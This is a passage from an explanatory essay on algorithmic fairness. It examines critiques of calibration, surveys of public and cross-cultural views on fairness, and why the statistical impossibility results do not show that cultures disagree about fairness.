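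Loi and Heitz, who co-wrote that reply with the philosophers, have also questioned calibration. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) treats unfairness as a kind of wrongful discrimination, which in its examples depends on whether one group ends up worse off on average. In one example, a film service tells users how likely they are to enjoy each film, and its scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Ann and Bob both watch any film with a score above 0.5, but Bob sits through more films he dislikes and misses more that he would have enjoyed. The same is true of men in general compared with women, so the lack of calibration is unfair in this case.

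The other example is a judge who decides on parole using the labels "high risk" and "low risk". The labels have equal error rates for men and women but are not calibrated, because men and women labeled "high risk" reoffend at different rates. The relevant harm is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend face the same risk of this harm, so Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge discriminates against neither group.

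One objection is that the example proves little because the labels come from a calibrated score. Loi and Heitz answer that the label determines whether a prisoner goes free. A more serious problem, which they also note, is that the example averages harm only over people who would not reoffend. Equal error rates need not mean equal harm when harm is averaged over everyone. For instance, the equal-error tool wrongly flags more people in group B than in group A, though the groups are the same size.

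*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes the usual reason for giving calibration special status, which is that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. But everyone belongs to many groups. In an example from Loi and Heitz, 80 of 100 released prisoners with a score of 0.8 reoffend, which matches the score. If 81 of the 100 are men and 80 of those men reoffend, the score is far too low for the men and far too high for the 19 women, none of whom reoffends. A tool could be calibrated for Black and white defendants and still have this fault.

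### Disagreement among the public

Few people outside the field have a view on predictive parity, so researchers have to infer which criterion someone's judgements follow, or explain several and ask them to choose. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) used the first method in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*. They recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for a scenario about predicting crime in the United States, and collected 100 responses to another about predicting skin cancer. In each test, participants saw ten imaginary people, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. They then chose the algorithm they thought more discriminatory. A program selected up to 20 tests per person to identify which of four criteria best fitted their answers.

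In the crime scenario, demographic parity matched the answers of 80 percent of participants, equal false negative rates matched 4 percent, and a version of predictive parity matched 2 percent. The other 14 percent did not clearly match any criterion. The researchers had expected most people to follow equal error rates. In the skin cancer scenario, demographic parity matched 73 percent. Men and women, liberals and conservatives, and older and younger participants gave similar answers. This is closer to the unanimous country than to a divided one, although the sample was young and 74 percent liberal. Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had argued for demographic parity.

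Demographic parity may have had an advantage, because participants could apply it without looking at the ten people's actual outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues checked this by showing smaller groups the disparities on all four criteria. Of the 20 people in each scenario, 17 still made choices that fitted demographic parity for crime, but only 9 did for cancer. One participant in the research asked afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?", which is close to the standard objection to demographic parity.

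In 2020 Harrison, Hanson and colleagues asked people about bail decisions. *Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) reports that a slim majority preferred equal false positive rates for white and African-American defendants, while a substantial minority preferred equal accuracy or demographic parity. People therefore disagreed about a single kind of decision. The result also differs from the one in the crime scenario a year earlier, and the difference could easily have been attributed to culture if the two studies had taken place in different countries. Kandul and colleagues think it may be due to context and to the way researchers ask. Presenting trade-offs openly can produce different answers from inferring a preference from a series of choices.

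Kandul and colleagues ran their own experiment at a laboratory in Zurich. The 109 participants were alike in some ways, with an average age of 23 and backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They considered a fictional American employment agency that gives some jobseekers coaching, and picked the best way to compare its treatment of Black and white jobseekers:

| What to compare between the groups | White jobseekers | Black jobseekers | Participants choosing it |
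|---|---|---|---|
| Share of those who would find work after coaching who get a place | 78% | 69% | 48 |
| Share of correct predictions | 77% | 72% | 25 |
| Share of all jobseekers who get a place | 88% | 67% | 22 |
| Share of all jobseekers who get a place and find work | 69% | 46% | 14 |

All four rows describe the same allocation, but the gap between the groups ranges from 5 to 23 percentage points. Participants who had chosen to compare correct predictions went on to rate the allocation's fairness at 4.2 on average, while those who had chosen demographic parity (the third row) rated it at 2.95.

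The split is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. About half of the participants reached their choice through questions about who benefits from coaching and who deserves it. Three of the six routes through those questions led to the first row, and these participants' choices did not differ significantly from picking a route at random. The choices of the unguided participants, however, clearly differed from chance.

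Stronger evidence of division comes from Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. They surveyed 1,193 residents of the United States, about half of them on hiring and half on bail. Each participant read about one algorithm, which either treated similar people alike whatever their group or favoured historically marginalised or privileged groups. People of all political views approved of equal treatment, but they disagreed about favouring marginalised groups. In hiring, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported an algorithm that did so. For bail, participants who were not white rated such an algorithm as fairer than white participants did.

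This survey did not test the three criteria, but it suggests a possible source of some disagreements about them. Participants also differed over which groups were marginalised, and in the bail study white participants were less likely to name racial minorities as marginalised. Part of the dispute may therefore be about facts, and that part would not count as fundamental disagreement. But telling participants that hiring or bail was systematically unjust did not change their ratings, so any factual disagreement is hard to correct with a paragraph of text.

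### One person, more than one criterion

Some people switch fairness criteria from one question to the next. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most with some technical knowledge, about a hospital's system for detecting cancer in two groups called Race A and Race B. The survey gave participants the accuracy of a model trained on each group alone, then asked them to rate three versions of a joint system. The first had the higher of the two accuracies for both groups, the second had the average for both, and the third kept the gap between them.

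Every participant answered all 28 questions, so the researchers could compare the same people's responses to different circumstances. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants thought it fairest for the joint system to be equally accurate too. When the separate models differed by ten percentage points, participants gave the highest average rating to the version that kept the gap. This preference is surprising because the equally accurate version would have served one group better without serving the other worse. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants took the original figures as a reference point.

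The apparent cause of a gap also mattered. Participants no longer clearly preferred to keep the gap when the group with better results also had three or twenty times as much training data, which would make the gap look like a result of data collection. The study is limited because only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey passed all the checks, and because it varied accuracy, not base rates. Still, it shows that the same people can want equality in one case and accept a disparity in another without any change in their culture.

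Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, held sessions of nearly two hours at the University of Glasgow in which participants without expertise in AI examined a model that rated people's credit as good or bad. The participants chose the characteristics on which it should not discriminate, such as age or gender, and matched each to a fairness measure. Of the 26 participants whose choices the researchers analysed, 20 used different measures for different characteristics. Eight used two measures, ten used three and two used four.

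One participant, for example, wanted the model to give the same answer if only an applicant's age changed, because "it's a question of treating people the same". The same participant chose equalized odds for foreign workers. Nobody in the study chose demographic parity, although it had been the clear favourite in the crime and cancer scenarios.

Participants could also invent their own measures, and did so 28 times, mostly by combining existing ones to get the advantages of each. One said of two measures that each compare individuals, "if we do one of these things another metric will also come true". That may be true of some pairs, but the impossibility results refute this assumption for the three criteria. These participants were in the same position as the citizens of the unanimous country before the engineers reported back. Later in the session, the researchers warned them that measures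 can conflict and invited them to reconsider their priorities, and 10 of the 26 did change their priorities.

Luo and colleagues deliberately recruited people of varied backgrounds, and their original 30 participants had ten nationalities. Differences between participants could be partly cultural, even though everyone took part in one city. The switching is harder to explain by culture, because each participant's nationality was the same when they considered age as when they considered foreign workers.

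Countries can each be divided and still differ from one another. If 70 percent of people in one country favoured equal error rates and only 30 percent did in another, there would be substantial disagreement within each country and a large difference between them. Taras and colleagues found that most of the variation in values lies within countries, but some remains between them. To detect such a difference, researchers need to ask people in several countries the same question.

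## What studies of fairness across cultures measure

Researchers have asked people in many countries the same questions about fairness, and the answers leave little doubt that cultures differ. But most of the questions were about how to divide money, and hardly any were about the errors a predictive tool makes.

### Bargaining in small-scale societies

In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a stranger. Both keep their shares if the stranger accepts, and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, and a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. But among university students in rich countries, the average offer is usually between 40 and 50 percent of the money.

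Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, ran this game and some related ones in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The selfish model failed in all of them, but in different ways. The average offer ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, to nearly 60 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga accepted almost every low offer, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half.

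Much of the variation between societies was correlated with how their economies work. Offers were higher where people bought and sold more in daily life (market integration) and where they gained more from working with others outside the family. A player's own age, sex or wealth did not consistently predict behaviour. Players also seem to have drawn on familiar situations. Among the Au and Gnau, accepting a large gift puts a person under an obligation, which may be why some players refused generous offers. The Orma of Kenya recognised a game in which players paid into a common pot as *harambee*, their usual way of collecting money for a school or a road.

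These results show large differences in behaviour, but an offer doesn't directly measure what the proposer thinks is fair. A proposer who thinks 30 percent is fair might still offer half to avoid a refusal. This complicates any conclusion about moral values, including some philosophers' conclusion that the results count against objective moral truth.

### Luck and merit in 60 countries

In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by asking people to divide money between two others, so participants had nothing to gain and did not have to fear a refusal. The study, published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, covers more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant, called a spectator, decided how to divide the money between two real online workers, one of whom had earned a bonus of 6 dollars and the other nothing.

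The researchers randomly assigned spectators to three groups. In the Luck group, a lottery had decided who got the bonus. In the Merit group, the bonus had gone to the more productive worker. Spectators in both groups could leave the money as it was, move some of it so that the workers had 4.50 and 1.50 dollars, or give each worker 3 dollars. In the Efficiency group, a lottery had also decided who got the bonus, but half of any money moved was lost, so an equal split left each worker with 2 dollars.

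The researchers measured the inequality a spectator left in place by dividing the difference between the two payments by their sum. For two people, this equals the Gini coefficient as the study uses it. It is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for the 4.50–1.50 split and 0 for equal pay. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, the worldwide average was 0.366 when the inequality came from a lottery and 0.678 when it came from performance. Making redistribution costly raised the lottery average only to 0.417. Switching from a lottery to performance therefore raised the average about six times as much as making redistribution costly did.

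In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) use these choices to distinguish three views of fairness. Egalitarians consider inequality unfair whether it comes from luck or performance. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck, and libertarians accept both. Each spectator saw only one situation, so the researchers can estimate how common each view is in a country but can't tell which view any individual holds.

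Suppose that in some country 70 percent of the Merit group and 40 percent of the Luck group accept the inequality. The 30 percent who equalise pay even when performance decided it are egalitarians, and the 40 percent who accept inequality from a lottery are libertarians. The remaining 30 percent, the difference between 70 and 40, are meritocrats. This calculation assumes that the groups are alike, which random assignment should ensure, and that hardly anyone accepts inequality from luck while rejecting it from performance.

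The shares also depend on what counts as accepting inequality. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that about 50 percent of people worldwide were meritocratic, 30 percent egalitarian and just under 20 percent libertarian. If any unequal split counted as acceptance, the libertarian share would have to be at least 37 percent, because the average was 0.366 and no spectator's score can exceed 1. The newspaper's figure makes sense only if libertarians are those who left the lottery winner with everything. Then about a third of the Luck group must have chosen the 4.50–1.50 split, and they don't clearly fit any of the three views. Similarly, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) found that a large share of MBA students at an Ivy League university fitted none of the three types.

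### What differs between countries

Most of the disagreement between countries is about luck. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) ranked all 60 countries in an early presentation of *Fairness Across the World*. The table gives the ranks of ten countries, where 1 is the lowest value and 60 the highest.

| Country | Inequality left after a lottery | Inequality left after performance decided | Difference performance made |
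|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 57 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 | 60 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 | 54 |
| France | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Japan | 25 | 39 | 44 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 50 |
| Germany | 37 | 29 | 28 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 1 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 2 |

Countries ranked next to each other may not really differ, but those at opposite ends of the scale differ widely. Norwegians mostly shared out a lottery win. In China and India, the majority opposed redistributing gains from luck, according to *Luck or merit?*, a University of Zurich release on AlphaGalileo. Il Sole 24 Ore put the share opposed lower, at 35 to 40 percent, for "China and parts of East Asia". That figure may be an average that includes countries such as Japan, where people accept much less inequality from luck than in China.

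Almås and her co-authors describe the meritocratic view as most common in the Western world. That is right on average, but some countries don't fit the pattern. Performance made a bigger difference to Egyptians than to Americans, and Germany ranked near the middle. The results also don't fit a single "non-Western" view of fairness. Bangladeshis and Chinese both responded little to performance, but when performance had decided the bonus, Bangladeshis left less inequality than anyone else, while the Chinese left more than everyone except Estonians and Vietnamese.

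In an earlier experiment comparing Norway and the United States, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accepted significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. The two countries had very similar shares of meritocrats and differed mainly in the views of everyone else, with many more libertarians in the United States and many more egalitarians in Norway.

Even these choices may not measure views about fairness alone. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) suspected that Chinese participants might be reluctant to make an active choice about other people's money. They ran a similar experiment with students at elite universities in China and France, and varied how unequal the starting split was. The Chinese students left the split unchanged more often than the French students, whether it was very unequal or relatively equal. A participant could do this because they believed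 that luck is a fair source of income or because they felt it was not their place to interfere.

Spectators given the same description may also understand the word "luck" differently. Bertil Tungodden, who co-wrote the study, said in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck, because everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who believes this may not see a lottery as arbitrary.

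### Variation within and between countries

The previous section imagined a country where 70 percent of people favour equal error rates and another where 30 percent do. We can measure how much of the disagreement is between the countries by scoring each person 1 if they favour equal error rates and 0 if they do not. If the countries have equal populations and p is the overall share in favour, the total variance is p(1 − p), and the part between countries is the average of (p_c − p)², where p_c is the share in favour in country c. Here p is 0.5, so the total is 0.25 and the part between countries is 0.2², or 0.04. So 16 percent of the variance is between the countries and 84 percent is within them, even though a referendum would have opposite results in the two countries.

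In *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, Bechert and Osberg (2026) analyzed answers from 51,582 people in 34 countries about what the chairman of a large national company and an unskilled factory worker should earn. Differences between countries accounted for only 4.9 percent of the variation in the ratio of the chairman's pay to the worker's. The median respondent's ratio, averaged across countries, was about 5 to 1, far below the actual ratios. Bechert and Osberg object to comparing national averages because these combine a fairly egalitarian majority, which is similar almost everywhere, with a minority that differs a lot from one country to another.

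Their method gives extreme answers a lot of weight, though. The least egalitarian fifth of respondents accounted for 86 percent of the variation within countries, and a few people who want a chairman to earn hundreds of times as much as a worker can make any difference between countries look small. The bonus experiment allowed only three answers, so extreme views can't distort its results this way, and the gap it found between Norway and China is hard to dismiss. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden also found large variation within and across countries when they had 64,000 people allocate money in tasks that measured universalism, the tendency to treat strangers no worse than members of one's own group.

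### Shared values with different priorities

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for agreement across cultures. They searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. The accounts indicated whether people considered the behaviour good or bad in 962 cases, and in 961 of those they considered it good. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where people could admire someone for openly taking another's property because it showed a lack of fear.

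This is more compatible with the results from the games than it may seem. The accounts show that people approve of a behaviour, but not how much weight they give it relative to other behaviours, and Curry and colleagues expect societies to rank the seven behaviours differently. Two societies could both approve of returning favours and deferring to superiors, but disagree about whether to return a favour when a superior has forbidden it. Agreeing on what is good doesn't settle such cases, just as the citizens who wanted all three statistical criteria still had to decide which to give up.

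### Dividing goods is not distributing errors

The views of fairness in these experiments don't correspond to the statistical criteria, so egalitarians need not favour demographic parity or meritocrats one of the others. An egalitarian spectator gives two workers the same pay, whereas demographic parity gives two groups the same selection rate and leaves the individuals who were selected as far ahead of the rest as before, so someone could consistently want either without the other.

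Meritocrats are even harder to match to a criterion. They want rewards to follow performance, but predictive parity and equalized odds both compare decisions with actual outcomes. The researchers told spectators in the Merit group which worker had been more productive. This corresponds to perfect prediction, under which the two criteria don't conflict. A country's share of meritocrats therefore doesn't show which criterion its people would keep if they had to choose.

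Telling every spectator the same facts is otherwise a strength of the design. *Fairness Across the World* (2026), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), points out that people with similar ideas about fairness may disagree about redistribution because they believe inequality has different causes. Fixing the cause separates these factual disagreements from moral ones. Studies of the statistical criteria likewise need to give every participant the same base rates and errors.

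### The four-country survey of fairness metrics

The closest study to the subject is a survey in which Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, asked 4,000 people, 1,000 each in China, France, Japan and the United States, to choose between fairness criteria directly. The samples matched each country's population by age and gender. The participants read explanations of four criteria under plain names:

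| Name in the survey | What has to be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Equal Number | The number of people selected, whatever the size of the groups |
| Equal Ratio | The share of each group selected (demographic parity) |
| Equal Probability for Qualified Candidates | The share of qualified people selected |
| Equal Probability for Qualified/Unqualified Candidates | The share of qualified people selected and the share of unqualified people selected (equalized odds) |

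The survey included neither calibration nor predictive parity as an option. The paper applies the term "predictive parity" to the two criteria in the bottom rows, but those concern error rates. Respondents therefore could not choose Northpointe's side of the COMPAS dispute over ProPublica's.

Participants then answered eight quiz questions, two on each criterion, and Sasaki and colleagues analysed the choices of the 1,532 people who got at least five right. Someone who picked at random from the four possible answers would pass about 3 percent of the time, so guessing was not a serious problem. But participants could pass even if they got both questions on equalized odds wrong. Pass rates also differed widely, from 51 percent in China and 50 percent in Japan to 28 percent in the United States and 24 percent in France.

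Participants considered three scenarios. In one, a sales company was hiring from a pool with far more men than women. In another, a teacher was giving an award for an art project, and some of the pupils had artists for parents. In the third, a sales company was giving awards to its employees. For each scenario, they rated all four criteria and then chose one or said they would use a different rule.

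#### What the participants chose

Country predicted participants' choices better than the other personal characteristics in the survey, including age, gender, religion and education. Equal opportunity, which means selecting the same share of qualified people from each group, was popular in every country. French participants chose equal numbers more often than participants from other countries did. Chinese participants' choices changed a good deal between scenarios, while the overall pattern in Japan and the United States stayed much the same.

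Sasaki and colleagues had expected Japan to resemble China, and France to resemble the United States. Instead, Japan resembled the United States. Religion made little difference within countries, and people of the same religion in different countries made noticeably different choices. These results are hard to attribute to broad cultural traditions such as "Asian" or "Western" ones. Living in a particular country seems to matter, but the reason could be the law, the schools or recent politics as easily as a shared moral outlook.

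The effect of country is statistically very clear, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁷ for the hiring scenario, but a tiny p-value does not mean a big effect. Cramér's V, a standard measure of the strength of such a relationship, runs from 0 if country makes no difference to choice to 1 if the relationship is as strong as possible. If the tests covered all five answers and all 1,532 people, the published p-values imply a V between 0.20 and 0.24 across the three scenarios. The square of V, about 0.05 here, is roughly analogous to the share of variation between countries, so most of the disagreement was again among people in the same country.

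Many participants also disagreed with themselves from one scenario to the next:

| Country | Passed the quiz | Same choice in all three scenarios | Same choice in two | Three different choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 512 | 39.5% | 45.5% | 15.0% |
| France | 240 | 34.6% | 50.0% | 15.4% |
| Japan | 496 | 40.1% | 44.9% | 14.9% |
| United States | 284 | 30.3% | 50.4% | 19.3% |

These choices were not random. If participants had picked one of the five answers by chance each time, only 4 percent would have given the same answer throughout, and 48 percent would have given three different ones. Still, between 60 and 70 percent of people in every country changed criteria at least once. Sasaki and colleagues were surprised that answers about hiring and employee awards were not more closely related, since both concern men and women at work. One possible reason is that the hiring scenario described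 men as having sold more in the past, while the awards scenario described women as having sold more.

#### What the questionnaire left out

The questionnaire came closest to stating a base rate in those remarks about past sales. The appendix, which prints the full English version, gives no figures for how many men and women in the scenarios were qualified, so participants had to imagine the difference. If people in one country pictured a gap of 5 percentage points and people in another pictured a gap of 30, they were judging different cases, and their answers could differ even if their views about fairness were the same.

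Participants were also never told that the criteria conflict, and the examples that taught them the criteria could easily have suggested that they don't. In the example for equalized odds, one group has 20 qualified and 15 unqualified people and the other has 40 and 30, so the base rate is 57 percent in both. Selecting 10 qualified and 5 unqualified people from the smaller group, and 20 and 10 from the larger, satisfies equalized odds. It also satisfies demographic parity, since 43 percent of each group is selected, and predictive parity, since two thirds of those selected from each group are qualified. The groups also have equal base rates in the correct answers to both quiz questions on equalized odds.

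In this example, equal numbers was the only criterion that clearly conflicted with the others, because one group was twice the size of the other. This may be relevant to the French result. When men greatly outnumber women among applicants, hiring equal numbers means hiring a much larger share of the women, such as 25 percent of the women and about 6 percent of the men if 50 of each are hired from 200 women and 800 men. Preferring equal numbers to demographic parity is a real difference of opinion, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that it reflects French universalism, the republican idea that all citizens are equal members of the state. But the impossibility results concern rates and hold whatever the sizes of the groups, so this preference is not a view about them.

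Differences in comprehension could also explain the result. Among all participants, those with fewer correct quiz answers chose equal numbers more often, and France had the lowest pass rate. Sasaki and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they included only people who understood the criteria accurately, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The printed questionnaire also has mistakes. Its explanation of Equal Ratio repeats the text for Equal Number almost word for word, although the example beneath it is correct. If the survey itself contained the same mistake, some participants who chose between these two criteria may not have known which was which.

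#### Can a single metric apply globally?

Sasaki and colleagues' results support the claim that the popularity of these four criteria differs among these four countries, but not their broader conclusion that "a single fairness metric cannot be applied globally". People can prefer different criteria and still find the same one acceptable. In the hiring scenario, participants in all four countries on average accepted most of the criteria as appropriate, and equal opportunity was a common first choice in every country. A company could use this survey to make a reasonable case for one rule in all four countries.

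If differences in first choices rule out a common metric for the world, they also rule one out for Japan, where no criterion won a majority and most people changed their choice between scenarios. The same reasoning would then call for a different metric for each scenario, and perhaps for each person, which might be right but would no longer be a conclusion about countries.

The survey doesn't measure how people in different countries would resolve the conflict between the criteria, because none of the participants knew about it. A participant who chose equalized odds may have assumed that it also made selections equally reliable for both groups.

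### A cleaner study

Such a study could pay real money, as the bonus experiment did, and use the tools from the example of groups A and B. The researchers would give online workers a test, then form two groups of 1,000, one with 500 people who had passed and the other with 300. An imperfect tool would decide who received a bonus. Spectators in every country would see the results of the equal-PPV, equal-error and equal-selection tools in plain counts, including how many people who had passed would miss out and how many who had failed would be paid. They would then choose which tool decided the bonuses for a real pair of groups. Like Almås and colleagues, the researchers would adjust the payments to local prices to keep the stakes comparable.

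Before choosing, spectators would learn that no tool can satisfy every fairness criterion at once. A quiz would check whether they understood this by asking, for example, what happens to the reliability of the bonuses in group B when the error rates become equal. No option would be the default, so that reluctance to interfere would not be mistaken for a view about fairness. Some spectators would see a version in which the tool takes money away instead of paying it out, since people may care about different errors when being flagged harms someone.

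The spectators would also need to know why fewer people in group B had passed. Otherwise they would supply their own explanations, and countries differ sharply over inequality that comes from luck. In one version, the researchers could give group B less time to practise, and in another they could let its members choose to practise less. A further version would have equal base rates, with 400 people passing in each group, and one tool that met all three criteria. If countries disagreed just as much about that tool, the conflict between the criteria could not be the reason for their disagreement.

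With only 240 French and 284 American participants left after the quiz, Sasaki and colleagues could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 9 percentage points between the two countries. With 1,000 in each country, that limit would fall to between 4 and 5 points. Researchers would also need to sample several regions of each country and record language and religion to tell a difference between cultures from a difference between countries.

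Each spectator would make several choices, one of them twice. The researchers could then divide the variation into four parts: between countries, between people in the same country, between one person's answers to different cases, and between one person's answers to the same case. The last part is noise, which researchers count as disagreement within the country when they ask each person only one question. Suppose 70 percent of spectators in one country and 30 percent in another chose the equal-error tool without being told the cause of the gap. If the difference remained when spectators in both countries heard the same cause, that would be good evidence that they want different fairness targets. If it mostly disappeared, they had been making different assumptions about group B.

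## How the two come to be confused

The impossibility results concern what tools can do, and the surveys concern what people think. Writers often describe both as findings about "definitions of fairness", and the shared phrase makes this argument look sound:

1. Fairness has several definitions.
2. These definitions cannot be reconciled.
3. Different cultures define fairness differently.
4. Therefore, the irreconcilable definitions belong to different cultures.

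Each of the first three statements is true in some sense, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

### Where the argument fails

In step 2, "definition" means a statistical criterion such as predictive parity, but in step 3 it means an idea about how people should treat one another, such as the view that rewards should follow performance. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) distinguishes conceptions of fairness, which are accounts of what fairness consists in, from metrics, which engineers can calculate. Its worked example starts from the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice and arrives at equal false positive rates for a system that affects people's finances. This requires a further argument about which errors do the most harm in that system. If missed cases did more harm, as they might in another system, the same theory might lead to a different metric. We therefore can't tell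 which metric either of two cultures would choose just from knowing that their conceptions of fairness differ.

"Cannot be reconciled" can mean that no tool can meet both fairness criteria at the given base rates, or that no amount of discussion would bring two people to agree.

The argument fails even if "definition" means a statistical criterion throughout. A bus can't stop at every village and also be the fastest way to the city. This doesn't show that one country values speed and another values frequent stops, though countries may differ in what they want from their buses. Most passengers anywhere would like both. To reach step 4, we would need evidence that people in one culture accept predictive parity and reject equal error rates, while people in another do the reverse, and that evidence would support step 4 without the theorem.

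Few people would defend the whole argument if it were written out, but it is easy to make part of the mistake. Someone might treat the theorem as evidence that cultures disagree, assign each criterion to a culture, or expect the conflict to disappear once each culture has chosen its own metric. The opposite error is to dismiss real cultural differences as mere mathematics. Several texts come close to one of these errors.

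### Treating the theorem as evidence about cultures

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Let D be the hypothesis that cultures disagree about fairness, and let I be the fact that the criteria conflict when base rates differ. I is a theorem, so

P(I | D) = P(I | not D) = 1.

Chouldechova's proof holds whether or not cultures disagree about fairness, so by Bayes' rule, learning its result should not change the probability that they do. Someone who thought disagreement was 60 percent likely before reading the proof should still think it 60 percent likely afterwards.

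An actual dispute is better evidence of disagreement, but the disagreement may not be between cultures. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) suggests that the two readings of COMPAS may reflect the different perspectives of its designers and ProPublica's journalists, which have more to do with their jobs than with their cultures. Interests can also divide people. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that equal error rates will often benefit one group and predictive parity another. In the earlier example, the equal-error tool flagged 80 more people in group B than the equal-PPV tool did, and none of those 80 had the outcome. Whatever their culture, members of group B would have good reason to prefer the equal-PPV tool.

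The *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, comes near this error. NIST (2023) writes that standards of fairness can be hard to define because "perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and may shift depending on application". Both reasons are true, but the explanation is incomplete, because an organisation working within one culture on one application would still have trouble setting a standard if base rates differed between groups.

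NIST doesn't mention the impossibility results in its section on fairness. Elsewhere in the guide, in a passage about trade-offs in general, it rightly explains that analysis can reveal a trade-off between measures, but that how to handle it depends on the values relevant to the context. NIST never says that fairness measures conflict because cultures differ, but a reader might conclude this by combining the two passages.

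Google's *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* asks governments and civil society for frameworks to balance competing definitions of fairness, and for guidance on which considerations should take priority in common situations, though the priorities will probably differ across cultures. On this wording, the definitions compete whatever the culture, and culture affects how people choose between them. Google PAIR's *What-If Tool*, a page about software for examining models, says that "as a culture we often lack consensus" about which type of fairness to apply, which places the disagreement within a single culture. It treats the trade-offs as a separate problem.

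### Assigning each criterion to a culture

*How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) calls fairness "a cultural construct" and says that people sometimes interpret it in ways that cannot be reconciled. In the paper's example, a fairness test might require full transparency about how a model behaves, while a community regards some of its knowledge as its own and does not want it disclosed. This is a clash of values that would remain even if every group had the same base rate, so it differs from the conflicts described by the impossibility results. Readers who know those results might still take the paper's remark about irreconcilable interpretations as a reference to them.

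Barcomb and colleagues claim that fairness metrics in general come from predominantly Western traditions of thought. They do not attribute calibration to one culture and equalized odds to another. If they are right, the criteria in the COMPAS dispute all come from the same traditions, so the conflict between them is not a sign of a clash between Western and non-Western ideas.

The same reply applies to the broader view that reducing fairness to a universal formula is itself Western. Its supporters may point to Confucian ethics as an alternative. At a 2024 Internet Governance Forum session, recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #205 Contextualising Fairness* (2024), the media scholar Yik Chan Chin contrasted Chinese accounts of fairness, which emphasise harmony and people's roles, with Western accounts, which emphasise autonomy and formal equality. She also reported that most countries accept the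 same core principles and differ mainly in the stories they tell about them. Harmony is not one of the three criteria and does not obviously favour any of them. A judge who valued it would still have to decide whether groups A and B should have equal error rates or equally reliable flags.

In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) make a narrower claim, that equalized odds and equal opportunity come from the legal system and ways of thinking of the United States. They contrast these criteria with India's reservations, which are constitutional quotas for disadvantaged communities. They may be right about the origin, but people can adopt ideas from elsewhere, as Europeans did with Indian numerals. Equal opportunity was popular in all four countries that Sasaki and colleagues surveyed. As Sambasivan and colleagues note, the United States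 has had quotas too, including New Deal quotas for Black workers and university quotas that discriminated against Jews, although its Supreme Court has since banned various kinds.

India's reservations also differ from demographic parity, which requires equal admission rates among applicants. Suppose a college reserves 25 of its 100 places for a community because it makes up a quarter of the population. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants come from that community and they fill just the reserved places, the college admits 25 percent of them and about 8 percent of everyone else.

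#### Values and factual assumptions

Even when people choose different criteria for deeply held reasons, those reasons may not be moral ones. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, set out to reveal the "embedded value systems" behind different approaches to fairness. They distinguish the qualities we would like to base a decision on, such as a college applicant's potential, from what we can observe, such as test scores. They call a procedure fair if applicants with similar underlying qualities get similar decisions.

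Whether this is achievable depends on how closely the observations match the qualities. If two applicants are equally able but one scored lower because she couldn't afford coaching, a procedure that uses only the scores has no basis for treating them alike. Friedler and colleagues show that fairness in this sense can be guaranteed only if we assume that "what you see is what you get", meaning that differences in the data closely match real differences between people. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups have similar underlying abilities and that a gap between their scores comes from the way we measure them. On that assumption, it makes sense to aim for similar results across groups.

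These two worldviews are largely claims about facts, though they are easily mistaken for the values of two cultures. Friedler and colleagues don't present them that way. Researchers can follow students through college to investigate, at least in part, whether a test measures ability equally well in two groups. Two admissions officers with identical values could choose different criteria because one trusts the test and the other doesn't. Their disagreement isn't fundamental if better data would settle it.

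Some of the disagreement may still be moral. Friedler and colleagues trace the wider debate to the questions of how far abilities are innate and measurable, and how far decisions about people should account for factors outside their control. The officers could agree that the lower score resulted from a lack of coaching and still disagree about whether the college should make up for it.

### Expecting a choice of metric to remove the conflict

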